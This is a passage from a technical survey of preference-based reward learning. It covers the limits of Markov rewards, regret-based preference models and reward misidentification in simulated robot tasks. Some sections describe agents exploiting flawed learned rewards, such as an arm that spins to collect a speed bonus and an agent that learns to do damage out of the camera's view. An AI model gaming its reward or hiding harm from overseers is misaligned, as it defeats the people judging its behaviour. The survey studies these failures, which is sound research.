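Their first result concerns tasks with several aims, each with its own reward function. A single Markov reward can express the combined ordering only if the ordering follows a weighted sum of those rewards. Suppose a person judges a walker by whichever is worse, its speed or its steadiness. A balanced gait scores 4 on both, a sprint scores 10 for speed and 0 for steadiness, and a cautious shuffle scores 0 and 10. The person ranks the balanced gait first. With weights w₁ and w₂, this requires

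4w₁ + 4w₂ > 10w₁ and 4w₁ + 4w₂ > 10w₂

Adding the two inequalities gives 8(w₁ + w₂) > 10(w₁ + w₂), which is impossible if higher speed and higher steadiness both make a gait better. The same theorem rules out "go as fast as possible, provided that steadiness reaches 5" and "put safety first, and use speed only to break ties", except in degenerate cases where one of the aims makes no difference.

Risk aversion is also hard to express. A person may prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one with an equal chance of earning 11 or 0, although the gamble earns 5.5 on average. Economists often model this with a curve that flattens as the total rises, such as the square root. The safe policy is then worth √5, or about 2.2, and the gamble ½ × √11, or about 1.7. But a Markov reward cannot generally turn the return into its square root, because the value of one more unit depends on how much the agent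 already has: the first unit adds 1 and the fifth adds about 0.24. Skalse and Abate prove that if two reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, one return must be a rescaled and shifted version of the other, which the square root is not. The proof requires a discount factor of at least 0.5, which nearly all applications have.

They note an exception for environments that branch like a tree, where the agent can reach each state in only one way. Each state then records the whole history, so the reward can depend on it. This is why a reward could express caution about a single jump over a ditch in the earlier example, once the utilities of the three outcomes were known.

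The last type of task, which Skalse and Abate call *modal*, depends on what the agent *could* do. An example is "always be able to return to the start". Suppose a house has a cellar door that locks behind the robot. A penalty for entering the cellar expresses the task in that house. In another house, the same penalty would be pointless if the cellar door did not lock, and it would not cover a balcony door that did. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can express any modal task in one known environment, but that no single reward can express the same task in every environment unless the task does not actually depend on what is possible. Someone comparing clips from the first house could therefore teach the robot to avoid the cellar without teaching it to avoid getting locked in.

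These results matter less if the only aim is to find one good policy, because any policy that takes a fixed action in each state is optimal under some Markov reward. Skalse and Abate require the reward to order all policies correctly because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the ranking of mediocre policies matters too. That seems reasonable here, since an agent spends most of its training on mediocre policies. But a reward that misorders a few of them may do little harm, and Skalse and Abate leave open how harmful an approximate reward would be.

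### When a Markov reward is enough

These limits seem to contradict the *reward hypothesis*, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004. According to this hypothesis, everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. Whether the hypothesis is true depends on the person's preferences.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave four conditions, or axioms, under which a person's choices between gambles maximise the expected value of some utility:

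- *Completeness*: the person can compare any two options.
- *Transitivity*: if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which one they prefer.

The lunch-box preferences can satisfy all four, with a utility of 1 for a mixed box and 0 for any other. The axioms do not require the utility to be a sum of step rewards, though. Such a sum also has to satisfy

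return(step, then A) − return(step, then B) = γ × (return(A) − return(B))

If two continuations begin in the same state, putting the same step in front of both cannot reverse their order. In the lunch box, however, the better continuation depends on what came before, since a sandwich is better after an apple and an apple is better after a sandwich.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling and colleagues, 2023) adds a fifth axiom to the four. According to Skalse and Abate, the five together are necessary and sufficient for a Markov reward to express the preferences. The result covers discounted rewards, average rewards and tasks that end, and it allows the discount to vary between transitions. The fifth axiom must exclude preferences like those about the lunch box, because they satisfy the other four.

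The reward hypothesis therefore holds for people whose preferences satisfy all five axioms, given what the state records. Skalse and Abate find axioms of this kind hard to use in practice. It is usually easier to ask whether the best next action depends on something the state leaves out.

### Giving the reward a memory

If nobody knows in advance which part of the past matters, the reward model can take all of it as input. *Preference Transformer* (Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to compute the reward for each step from the states and actions in the clip so far. It also gives each step a weight, and the weighted sum of rewards replaces the return in the Bradley–Terry formula. Such a reward can represent the lunch-box ranking.

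Another option is a learned memory. A recurrent network processes the trajectory one step at a time and updates a short list of numbers, and the reward depends on the current step and this list. The network has to learn from the comparisons what information to store.

Both options make learning harder. Abel and colleagues point out that the number of possible histories grows enormously with length. A reward that reads the full history could fit any consistent ranking by memorising the trajectories, so it predicts new comparisons well only if the network happens to favour the right patterns. People also usually compare clips of a second or two, and these comparisons cannot show whether they care about something that happened a minute earlier. The policy also needs the same memory as the reward. If a person sometimes fills the first compartment, a robot that cannot see what is in it cannot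 choose the right item for the second, even with a perfect reward.

A designer who knows the structure of the task can specify the memory by hand. *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) uses a *deterministic finite automaton*, a diagram of numbered stages with rules for moving between them. In one test world, the agent has to fetch a key, use it to take a sword from a chest, pick up a shield and then fight a dragon. The automaton moves to a new stage when the agent completes the next part of the task. The learned reward depends on the agent's state, its action and the current stage, so the same step towards the dragon can earn more with a sword than without one.

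The automaton also replaces the person who ranks trajectories. A program gives each trajectory a score:

score = w_s × (parts completed in the right order) − w_d × (distance to the next part)

The weight w_s is much larger than w_d. With weights of 10 and 1, an agent that has the key and stands four squares from its next target scores 6, and one that stands a single square from the key scores −1. The program uses only the order of the scores. It trains the reward with a *margin loss* instead of the Bradley–Terry loss:

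loss = max(0, m − (return of the preferred trajectory − return of the other))

If the margin m is 1 and the predicted returns are 2 for the preferred trajectory and 1.5 for the other, the loss is 0.5. The loss falls to zero once the preferred trajectory's predicted return is higher by at least 1.

Alinejad and colleagues tested this in six simulated worlds, including one where a warehouse robot has to fetch a scanner, scan a zone, return the scanner, collect an item and deliver it. They compared a version that learns the reward once with one that keeps updating it as the policy improves. Both learned competitively in all six worlds, and often faster than agents with hand-written rewards or rewards taken directly from the automaton.

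The paper also proves that the learned policy is close to optimal, but the proof assumes that the learned return is numerically close to the true one on most trajectories. Rankings alone do not guarantee this. The paper acknowledges that automata are difficult to build for large tasks and that the method requires the agent to observe the full state. Its claim to avoid reward engineering is somewhat overstated, because a designer still has to list the parts of the task, order them and choose a measure of distance. The stage number should help just as much if people do the ranking, but the experiments do not test this.

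*Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, 2025) defines a task by tests on whole trajectories, such as whether the robot reached a certain speed and whether it stayed upright. A program compares trajectories by their test results, and a network learns from these comparisons to assign a return to each whole trajectory. This return need not be a sum of step rewards, so it can represent "at least 5 for steadiness" or "one of each". But training the policy still requires a reward for every step, so Yu and colleagues train a second network whose step rewards add up as closely as possible to the learned return.

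The earlier limit applies again at this stage if the second network sees only the current state and action. In the lunch box example, the learned return could be 1 for the mixed boxes and 0 for the others, but the closest sum of step rewards gives every box ½. The method matched or outperformed hand-written rewards on a standard set of simulated robots, so the limit may matter little for movements whose quality builds up steadily.

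### Cycles and disagreement

The learned reward cannot express rankings that contradict one another, such as a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. Any numerical score puts trajectories in order, so giving the reward more memory does not help.

A cycle can come from a group of people who are each consistent. Suppose three people rank a fast, a steady and a quiet gait:

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
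|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Fast | Steady | Quiet |
| Ben | Steady | Quiet | Fast |
| Chloe | Quiet | Fast | Steady |

Two of the three people prefer a fast gait to a steady one, two prefer steady to quiet, and two prefer quiet to fast. If the program asks about each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three gaits the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. The agent may then learn any of the three gaits.

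If the program shows people some pairs more often than others, those frequencies can determine which gait the learned reward ranks first. Suppose people compare fast with steady and steady with quiet ten times as often as quiet with fast. The best fit then ranks the fast gait first and predicts that people will choose it over the quiet one 74% of the time, although two thirds of them choose the quiet one. Programs that select pairs by disagreement among reward models also show some pairs more often than others, so they could have this effect without anyone noticing.

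The reward model treats disagreement between people as if it were one person's uncertainty, which causes problems even when the group's preferences contain no cycle. Suppose 60% of people rank the gaits fast, medium, slow, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. The fitted reward puts the fast gait first, so the agent learns the gait that 40% of people like least. With an even split, all three gaits get the same score, just as they would if everyone were indifferent.

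A game-theoretic method drops the score and learns the probability that people prefer one trajectory to another for each pair. It then looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to language models. With the cyclic preferences above, the solution is to use each gait a third of the time. Against the fast gait, this mixture is preferred with probability

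⅓ × ½ + ⅓ × ⅓ + ⅓ × ⅔ = ½

where the terms stand for the fast, steady and quiet gaits. The result is the same against the other two.

Such a solution always exists when there are finitely many options, and it does not depend on how often the program queries each pair, as long as the program estimates the probabilities well. But a robot that picks its gait at random may please nobody. The method also does not protect minorities. In the 60–40 example, the fast gait beats both others, so the solution always uses it. Without a score for each trajectory, the agent cannot maximise a reward, so training has to pit policies against each other.

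### When neither option is better

A learned reward can't express that a person finds two trajectories incomparable. Someone may be unable to rank a fast, stumbling walk against a slow, smooth one, or to call them equally good, which violates the completeness axiom. The training loop in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) discarded such pairs, although an inability to choose can reveal a conflict between the person's aims.

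Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let people give four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Each trajectory has one utility per objective. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the first trajectory's advantages in speed and steadiness, the model gives each answer a score:

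first better: (δ₁ + δ₂) / 2

second better: −(δ₁ + δ₂) / 2

equally good: α

incomparable: κ × |δ₁ − δ₂| / √2 + β

The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all four exponentials. The constants α and β set how readily the person gives the last two answers, and κ sets how sensitive they are to conflict. With α = 1, β = 0 and κ = 0.5, the model predicts:

| Advantage in speed and steadiness | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable |
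|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 84% | 0.2% | 11% | 4% |
| 0 and 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 3 and −3 | 8% | 8% | 21% | 64% |

A Bradley–Terry model based on the sum of the two utilities would predict 50% in both lower rows. The new model can distinguish indifference from conflict, and it reduces to Bradley–Terry if there is only one objective and people never answer "equally good" or "incomparable".

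The extra answers make the model harder to fit. An "incomparable" answer does not show which trajectory is faster and which is steadier, so advantages of 3 and −3 fit it as well as −3 and 3, with a loss of 0.45 either way. At the midpoint, 0 and 0, the loss is 1.74. Training can therefore settle on a poor solution where every small change increases the loss. Drago and colleagues prove that any model with sensible predictions for all four answers has this problem when there are two or more objectives. Their guarantee for such a solution includes an error that grows with the share of incomparable answers and does not shrink with more data. For two objectives, they also give a way to find the best solution.

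The answers always determine the sum of the utilities, but what else they determine depends on the number of objectives. With two objectives, they also determine the separate utilities, except for which is which and how strongly the two conflict. Any policy that is best for some weighting of the learned objectives is also best for some weighting of the true ones, although the learned objectives may not cover the most lopsided trade-offs. With three objectives, infinitely many sets of utilities fit the same answers, and the guarantee becomes approximate for weightings far from equal. With more than three, the guarantee covers only weightings close to equal, and this range narrows as the number of objectives grows.

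These results assume that the designer knows the number of objectives and that each utility is a weighted sum of known features. The work is mainly theoretical, with a small grid world as an illustration, so it does not show whether people use "incomparable" as the model assumes. People may also answer "incomparable" because a clip is unclear. Since each utility is still a sum over steps, the model cannot express the lunch-box ranking either. That ranking would require "apple, sandwich" to be at least as good as "apple, apple" on every objective and better on at least one, and likewise for "sandwich, apple" over "sandwich, sandwich", which leads to the same contradiction as before.

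## Do people rank outcomes or the quality of decisions?

Most of the methods so far apply the Bradley–Terry formula to each clip's *partial return*, the sum of the rewards inside it. Drago and colleagues noted in 2026 that this is still the most common choice. If people choose by partial return, where a clip leaves the agent doesn't affect their choice.

Suppose a delivery van starts four steps from its destination. Each step has a reward of −1, a coin has a reward of +1, and reaching the destination has a reward of +50 and ends the episode. A person compares two clips, each three steps long. In the first, the van drives straight towards the destination, and the clip stops one step short. In the second, the van picks up a coin on its first step, then wanders off and ends seven steps away. The partial returns are −3 and −2, so the model gives the second clip a 73% chance of being preferred.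 Most people would surely pick the first. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example with the same rewards.

### Scoring a clip by its regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. Let V\*(s) be the highest expected return from state s, and Q\*(s, a) the expected return from taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards. The *optimal advantage* of the action is

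A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

which is 0 for a best action and negative for any other. The *regret* of a clip adds up the shortfalls, and the clip with less regret is more likely to win:

regret = Σ (V\*(s_t) − Q\*(s_t, a_t)) = −Σ A\*(s_t, a_t)

P(1 ≻ 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret₂ − regret₁)))

When every action has a certain result, the values of the states in between cancel, which leaves

regret = V\*(start) − (partial return + V\*(end))

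The van's best return from its starting point is 50 − 4 = 46. The first clip ends in a state worth 49, so its regret is 46 − (−3 + 49) = 0. The second ends in a state worth 43, so its regret is 46 − (−2 + 43) = 5. The regret model therefore gives the first clip a 99% chance of being preferred. If both clips had started in the same place and run to the end of the episode, the two models would have predicted the same preference probabilities.

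When chance affects the result, the last formula no longer equals regret. It still defines a usable score, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the *change in expected return*: partial return + V\*(end) − V\*(start). In the ditch example, the robot's jump succeeds half the time. If a successful jump is worth 1, the bridge 0.2 and falling in 0, jumping is the best decision, worth 0.5 on average. The table gives the scores for both examples, with regret negated so that higher is always better.

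| Clip | Partial return | Minus regret | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van heads for its destination | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Van takes the coin and wanders off | −2 | −5 | −5 |
| Robot jumps and gets across | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Robot takes the bridge | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Robot jumps and falls in | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Someone who judged by regret would prefer the clip of the robot in the ditch to the clip of it crossing safely by the bridge. Such answers would be useful because they show that the robot should jump, which a ranking of outcomes cannot show. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always determine which policies are optimal, even if people never make mistakes and nobody knows the discount factor. They suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the experimenter asks.

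### How people chose in a delivery game

To test the two models, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and taught them a game about driving a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The instructions gave the scoring in dollars. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each step cost $1 or $2, depending on the road surface, and some cells held a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that cost $1. After driving the van, the participants compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. Knox and colleagues removed the answers of people who had misunderstood the game, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

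Since everyone had learned the same reward function, the experimenters could calculate both scores for every clip and see which predicted the answers better. The average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for a model that always says 50%. These losses are equivalent to giving every chosen answer a probability of about 57% for regret and 54% for partial return. Regret predicted the answers better, but neither score predicted individual answers well. Some participants answered that two clips were the same, and no model can get below 0.69 on those answers. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to pick the clip that left the van better placed.

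This is good evidence that people consider what a clip leads to, but it is no evidence that they disregard luck. Every move in the game was deterministic, and in that case regret and the change in expected return rank clips identically if the clips start in the same state. A simple preference for clips that end in promising states would fit the data equally well.

With about 18 to 91 answers, the rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the partial return model. With 181 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, although the regret model usually did slightly better. Knox and colleagues had chosen some of the pairs to help the partial return model. Without those pairs, it did worse than random driving.

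### Mistaking a good action for the goal

Nearly everyone still fits comparisons with partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that the partial return and regret models both add up one number per step and put the difference between the sums through the same curve. If people judge by regret, the numbers that best explain their answers are therefore the optimal advantages, which the usual algorithm then treats as rewards. These advantages show which action is good at each moment in the environment that people had in mind, but they do not contain the goal that makes it good.

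A small grid shows why this can still work. Eight cells form a ring, and the episode ends at the goal cell. From cell 1, a robot can go right through cells 2 and 3 and reach the goal in three steps, or go left through a side passage and reach it in five. Each step gives a reward of −1, so the best returns from cells 1, 2 and 3 are −3, −2 and −1. Moving right has an advantage of 0 from each of these cells. Moving left has an advantage of −2, because it uses up a step and leaves the robot one step further from the goal.

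If the robot receives these advantages as rewards, it still goes right, since going right earns 0 and turning back earns −2. More generally, when the highest reward in every state is 0, no policy can earn more than 0 in total, and a policy earns exactly 0 only by always taking zero-reward actions. With exact advantages, those are the actions that are optimal under the true reward.

The advantages also make learning easier. They equal the true reward plus potential shaping, with V\* as the potential, so the robot learns at each step whether it has made a mistake and doesn't need to plan ahead. In simulated grids, a standard algorithm learned faster from estimated advantages than from the true reward. Knox and colleagues suggest that this explains why the partial return model has worked so well in practice, even though that model describes people's preferences poorly.

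However, the estimates are rarely exact. Comparisons of equally long clips cannot determine whether every step carries a constant bonus. Suppose the algorithm adds 1.2 to every number in the ring. Going right then earns 1.2 and going left earns −0.8, so the robot gains 0.4 each time it steps right and back again. Without discounting, it does best by never reaching the goal. If the numbers are too low, the agent will hurry to end an episode that it should have prolonged. An agent avoids both errors if it treats the numbers as advantages and takes the action with the highest one, because adding a constant to every number doesn't change which is highest.

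Knox and colleagues compared these two ways of using the numbers in 1,080 runs on small grids, with a program that chose between clips by regret. The results differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the better way could be predicted from whether some loop had a positive total and whether the best policy ended the episode. A partial remedy is to let clips continue past the end of the episode, with a reward of 0 for every further step. In the experiments, this moved the highest number in each state closer to 0, though not all the way.

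A change in the environment can cause a different failure, even if the constant is correct. Suppose the door between cell 3 and the goal jams. A robot with the true reward turns back and takes the side passage, for a total reward of −7. A robot with the old advantages as rewards keeps pushing against the door forever, because each push earns 0 and each of the three steps back to the passage earns −2.

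Ordinary shaping would not have this effect, because it depends on the cell the robot reaches, so a push that goes nowhere would lower the robot's total reward by 1. An advantage is assigned to the action and reflects the result that action used to have. The robot has learned to go right from cell 3, and nothing in its reward refers to the goal on the other side of the door. Knox and colleagues mention changed environments as one reason to want a real reward function.

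Chatbot training largely avoids these problems because it usually optimizes each answer as if the conversation ended there. This is correct if the learned score is an advantage, since the best answer is the one with the highest advantage, but hard to justify if the score is a reward, which should be added up over the whole conversation. The training procedure therefore makes more sense if people judge decisions.

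### From advantages straight to a policy

Fitting the regret model properly is hard because the algorithm needs V\* and Q\* for the reward it is learning, and both change whenever the reward does. In 2022, Knox and colleagues approximated them using a set of policies prepared in advance and a reward that was a weighted sum of known features. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) avoids the calculation by not learning a reward function.

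Its derivation uses the same bonus for varied actions as soft actor-critic. With such a bonus, the optimal policy and the optimal advantage determine each other:

A\*(s, a) = α ln π\*(a | s)

where α sets the size of the bonus. Suppose two actions have Q\* values of 1 and 0, and α is 1. The optimal policy takes them with probabilities of 73% and 27%. The value of the state, including the bonus, is ln(e¹ + e⁰) = 1.31, so the advantages are −0.31 and −1.31, which are the logarithms of 0.73 and 0.27. Replacing the advantages in the regret model with these logarithms gives

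P(1 ≻ 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S₁ − S₂))), with S = Σ γ^t α ln π(a_t | s_t)

Training adjusts the policy π until these probabilities match people's answers. The loss is close to the likelihood loss described earlier, with discounting added, but it follows from an assumption about what people judge. The arbitrary constant is gone because the probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1. The earlier objection about luck is also weaker, since people who judge decisions would not prefer a clip because of a lucky gust of wind.

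The method finds the optimal policy if it has unlimited answers that follow the regret model. With a limited number, many policies fit the answers equally well, and some favour actions that appear in no clip. The 2023 paper therefore gives the rejected clip slightly less weight in the formula, so that policies close to the recorded behaviour score better.

The first tests of contrastive preference learning used six simulated robot-arm tasks, with a program comparing 64-step clips by estimated regret. Given readings of the robot's state and one comparison for every two clips, the method beat earlier methods on five tasks. Given camera images instead, it did about as well as a method that first learned a reward and then a policy, but it trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and had less than a quarter as many parameters. The program compared clips in the way the method assumes people do, so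 these results give little evidence about how people compare them.

Results with human answers were more mixed. On four datasets of 100 or 500 comparisons, the method scored higher than the reward-learning method on three (109 against 89 for one set of hopping clips) but much lower on a set of walking clips (48 against 72). The Preference Transformer, which reads the history, did about as well or better on three of the four. *Contrastive Preference Learning* suggests that the poor result arose because one person had supplied all the answers for that set by following rules planned in advance, which may not resemble regret. With so few answers, the method also needed an extra network to predict people's choices between whole clips.

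### What people believe and what they can see

To judge a decision, people need some idea of what it will lead to. The regret model assumes that this idea is correct, which Knox and colleagues acknowledge is less likely when people have little expertise. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which a mistaken belief leads an algorithm to infer the wrong reward. A person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly, and each step gives a reward of -1. Clip A shows one step to the left edge of a grid, and clip B shows two steps that bring the robot closer to the treasure. If the person wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure, they will choose A. An algorithm that knows the real grid and assumes the regret model will treat this choice as evidence that going left was a good decision, and so infer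 a large reward on the left.

Marklund and Van Roy score a clip by its *bootstrapped return* instead:

score = r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1} + V(s_T)

Here V(s_T) is the person's own estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. The algorithm fits the reward and this estimate together, and can separate them because the reward counts every time a clip passes through a state, while the estimate counts only at the state where the clip ends. In the treasure example, a high estimate at the left edge explains the choice of A, so the fitted reward stays on the treasure. The agent then discards the estimate and maximizes the reward using its own information about the grid.

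Marklund and Van Roy prove that this reward matches the person's goal if some reward expresses that goal and people compare clips by imagining a future for each one. They tested the method on a grid of 25 cells with two simulated people who wanted the robot in the same corner, one of whom believed the robot could pass through walls and come out on the opposite side. The algorithm recovered the same reward from both, but it took about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for 25 cells. It learned faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the person's estimates of the future then cancel. Getting clips to end in the same state is easy on a grid but much harder with a walking robot.

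The bootstrapped model also covers people who choose by partial return, because the fitted estimate can be 0 everywhere. If people judge by regret and hold false beliefs, none of the three models recovers the goal.

Assuming that people choose by regret is also risky if they actually choose by partial return. Suppose each step spent staying in a good state gives a reward of −0.1, leaving it gives 0, and each step in a bad state gives −1. Someone who chooses by partial return will prefer a one-step clip of leaving the good state to one of staying. An algorithm that assumes regret will treat leaving as the better decision, and the agent will end up in the bad state.

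As evidence that people look ahead, Marklund and Van Roy cite a 2017 suggestion by Christiano and colleagues that learned reward functions also reward actions leading up to something good. But they based this suggestion on answers from a program that counted only the rewards inside each clip, so the fitting process may produce the effect by itself.

A person may also be wrong about what happened during a clip because the video didn't show it, as with the torques in the 2017 robot tasks. Suppose a household robot can carry a box slowly round a table for a return of 8. A short cut would return 10, but the robot always knocks over a vase on the way, which reduces the return to 5. The vase is behind the sofa, where the camera doesn't show it. If the person thinks there is a 10% chance that something broke out of view, they value the short cut at 9.5 and prefer it 82% of the time. If they could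 see everything, they would prefer the slow route 95% of the time.

Collecting more judgments of clips from the same camera will only reinforce the wrong ranking, and the agent may learn to do damage out of view. The bootstrapped return does not solve this, because V(s_T) covers beliefs about what happens after the clip, not about what was hidden during it. Correcting the judgments would require information about both what the camera missed and what the person assumed had happened there.

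### Teaching people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried instead to make people's answers fit the algorithm's assumption. They used the delivery game again and taught everyone its rewards, aiming to change how people turned those rewards into choices, not what they wanted. Some groups saw each clip's partial return or regret on the screen, which is only a test of principle because it requires knowing the reward that the algorithm is supposed to learn. Other groups learned to calculate one of the two scores before they began, and practised with feedback.

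The simplest change was to the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Other groups answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which targeted partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which targeted regret. The table compares each group with its control group. The last column is based on a visual comparison of how often the learned rewards led to near-optimal driving.

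| Change | Target | People per group | Answers closer to the target? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on screen | Partial return | 39–42 | Yes | Yes |
| Score on screen | Regret | 42–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 | Yes | Yes |
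| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
| Different question | Partial return | 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Different question | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

People can evidently learn to answer by either partial return or regret, but answers that fit a preference model more closely do not guarantee a better learned reward. Training people to use partial return in the original game made the learned reward worse, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to gaps in what such answers can determine about the reward. In the new game, training people to use regret improved the learned reward without bringing their answers any closer to the regret model. Something other than a closer fit must therefore explain the improvement, and with ten people in a group, it may be chance.

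Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think the regret training did not carry over because it was tiring. Participants had to learn a difficult calculation and then a second game, and they reported more trouble concentrating than those trained in partial return. There was also less room for improvement, because regret already fitted untrained people's answers better than partial return fitted the answers of people trained in it.

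A further experiment added chance, which the 2022 study lacked. Tunnels on the map moved the van to another tunnel at random, so a good decision could turn out badly. The question about decision-making did not bring answers significantly closer to regret. Another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to bring out the change in expected return, but it shifted answers significantly towards regret instead. These results, from groups of ten people, leave it unclear how people weigh luck against judgement. They also show that the effect of a question's wording is hard to predict.

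Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest deliberately asking people both kinds of question, about outcomes and about decisions. Winning a lottery is a better outcome than losing it, even though buying the ticket was a bad decision. If each answer is labeled with the kind of question asked, an algorithm can use both to learn that the prize is worth having and that the ticket is not worth its price.

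## Does the learned reward capture the goal or features that accompany it?

Suppose a robot arm feeds a patient with a spoon, and a reward model learns from comparisons of recorded attempts. In almost every recording the spoon stays in front of the patient's face, so moving it towards the back of the head also brings it closer to the mouth. The reward model can learn "further back is better" instead of "closer to the mouth is better", because both rules predict the same winner in nearly every comparison. An agent trained on the wrong rule moves the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

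Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, observed this in a simulated feeding robot. They call it *reward misidentification* when a learned reward predicts unseen comparisons well but a policy trained on it does badly by the true reward. This differs from potential shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, and from the lunch-box problem, where no Markov reward could express the ranking. For the feeding robot, a correct reward function existed and the reward model was given the information needed to learn it, but it learned a different function that fitted the recordings about as well.

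### Why a good test score is not enough

To test a reward model, experimenters hold back some comparisons and count how many it predicts correctly. These usually come from the same source as the training comparisons, so if the spoon rarely goes behind the head in the training clips, it rarely does in the test clips either. A good score shows that the model has not just memorised answers, but it is little evidence of how the model would reward behaviour that nobody recorded. Reinforcement learning then searches for the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, whether or not that behaviour was recorded.

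If the learned reward is wrong by at most ε on every step the agent could take, the policy that maximises it has a regret of at most 2ε / (1 − γ), a term that also appears in D-REX's condition. Regret is how far the policy's true return falls short of the best possible, and the factor of 2 is there because the learned reward can overrate the chosen policy and underrate the best one. With γ = 0.99 and a small ε, regret stays small. But a test on recorded behaviour can only measure the *average* error over recorded steps. If one movement accounts for one in 10,000 of those steps and the average error is 0.001, the error on that movement can be as large as 10. If an agent then discovers the movement and repeats it on every step, the learned reward would overestimate its discounted return by 1,000. A low average error therefore guarantees low regret only if the recordings contain enough of everything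 the agent could do. Accuracy on comparisons is an even weaker check, because it only tests whether the model puts clips in the right order.

### Three tasks for a robot arm

Tien and colleagues tested three simulated tasks. In one, a two-jointed arm had to move its fingertip to a target. In the others, a robot fed a patient or scratched an itch on the patient's arm. To get good and bad trajectories, they replaced between 0% and 100% of the actions of a policy trained on the true reward with random ones, much as D-REX does. A program compared every pair of 324 trajectories by their true returns, which gave 52,326 comparisons. The test set had 1,770 comparisons of other trajectories.

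| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

A poor policy could also mean that the reinforcement learning algorithm had failed. To check, Tien and colleagues calculated the return of both policies under the learned reward. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277, while the far better policy scored only 124. The order was the same in the other two tasks, so the algorithm had maximised a bad reward.

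The reaching arm folded up and spun. In the recordings, faster joints were associated with slightly higher rewards, and the reward model had learned a small bonus for joint speed. This did little harm on the recordings, where the model correctly ranked a folded arm below one that touched the target. But no recording showed an arm spinning very fast, and at such speeds the bonus outweighed the rest of the reward.

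More comparisons helped substantially in only one task. As the number of comparisons rose from 780 to 52,326, success rose from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in reaching and from 0% to 1% in scratching. The extra comparisons came from the same kind of recordings, so they presumably repeated most of the same misleading patterns.

Some of the reward model's inputs have no effect on the true reward. For the reaching arm, these *distractor features* include the angles and speeds of its joints. Removing them greatly improved the policy, which performed worse the more of them remained. Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task, because the error involved a relevant input, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. The model rewarded a change in one direction when it should have rewarded a smaller distance. Removing distractors also requires the designer to know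 which inputs are irrelevant, and therefore to know quite a lot about the reward already.

Hiding a relevant input from the reward model does more damage. When its input left out the pieces of food, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and success fell from 97% to 4%. (The 97% is far above the 60% in the table, so results clearly vary between experiments.) A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without this information, so the robot can evidently feed someone without it, but the reward model needed it to learn what people's rankings were based on.

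Labelling mistakes also made the policies worse without lowering the reward models' test accuracy. One simulated labeller chose according to the Bradley–Terry model and was wrong on just under 3% of pairs. Reward models trained on its answers had test accuracies at least as high as those trained on perfect answers, but they produced much worse policies. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

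Tien and colleagues used EPIC to look for the reason. EPIC measures the distance between two reward functions, ignoring scale and potential shaping, and its result depends on the states and actions used for the comparison. The reward trained with mistakes was closer to the true reward than the one trained without them on the recordings (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the behaviour that agents produced in reinforcement learning (0.164 against 0.130). These are averages of three runs and the differences are small, but they fit the idea that the problem starts when the agent's behaviour departs from the recordings.

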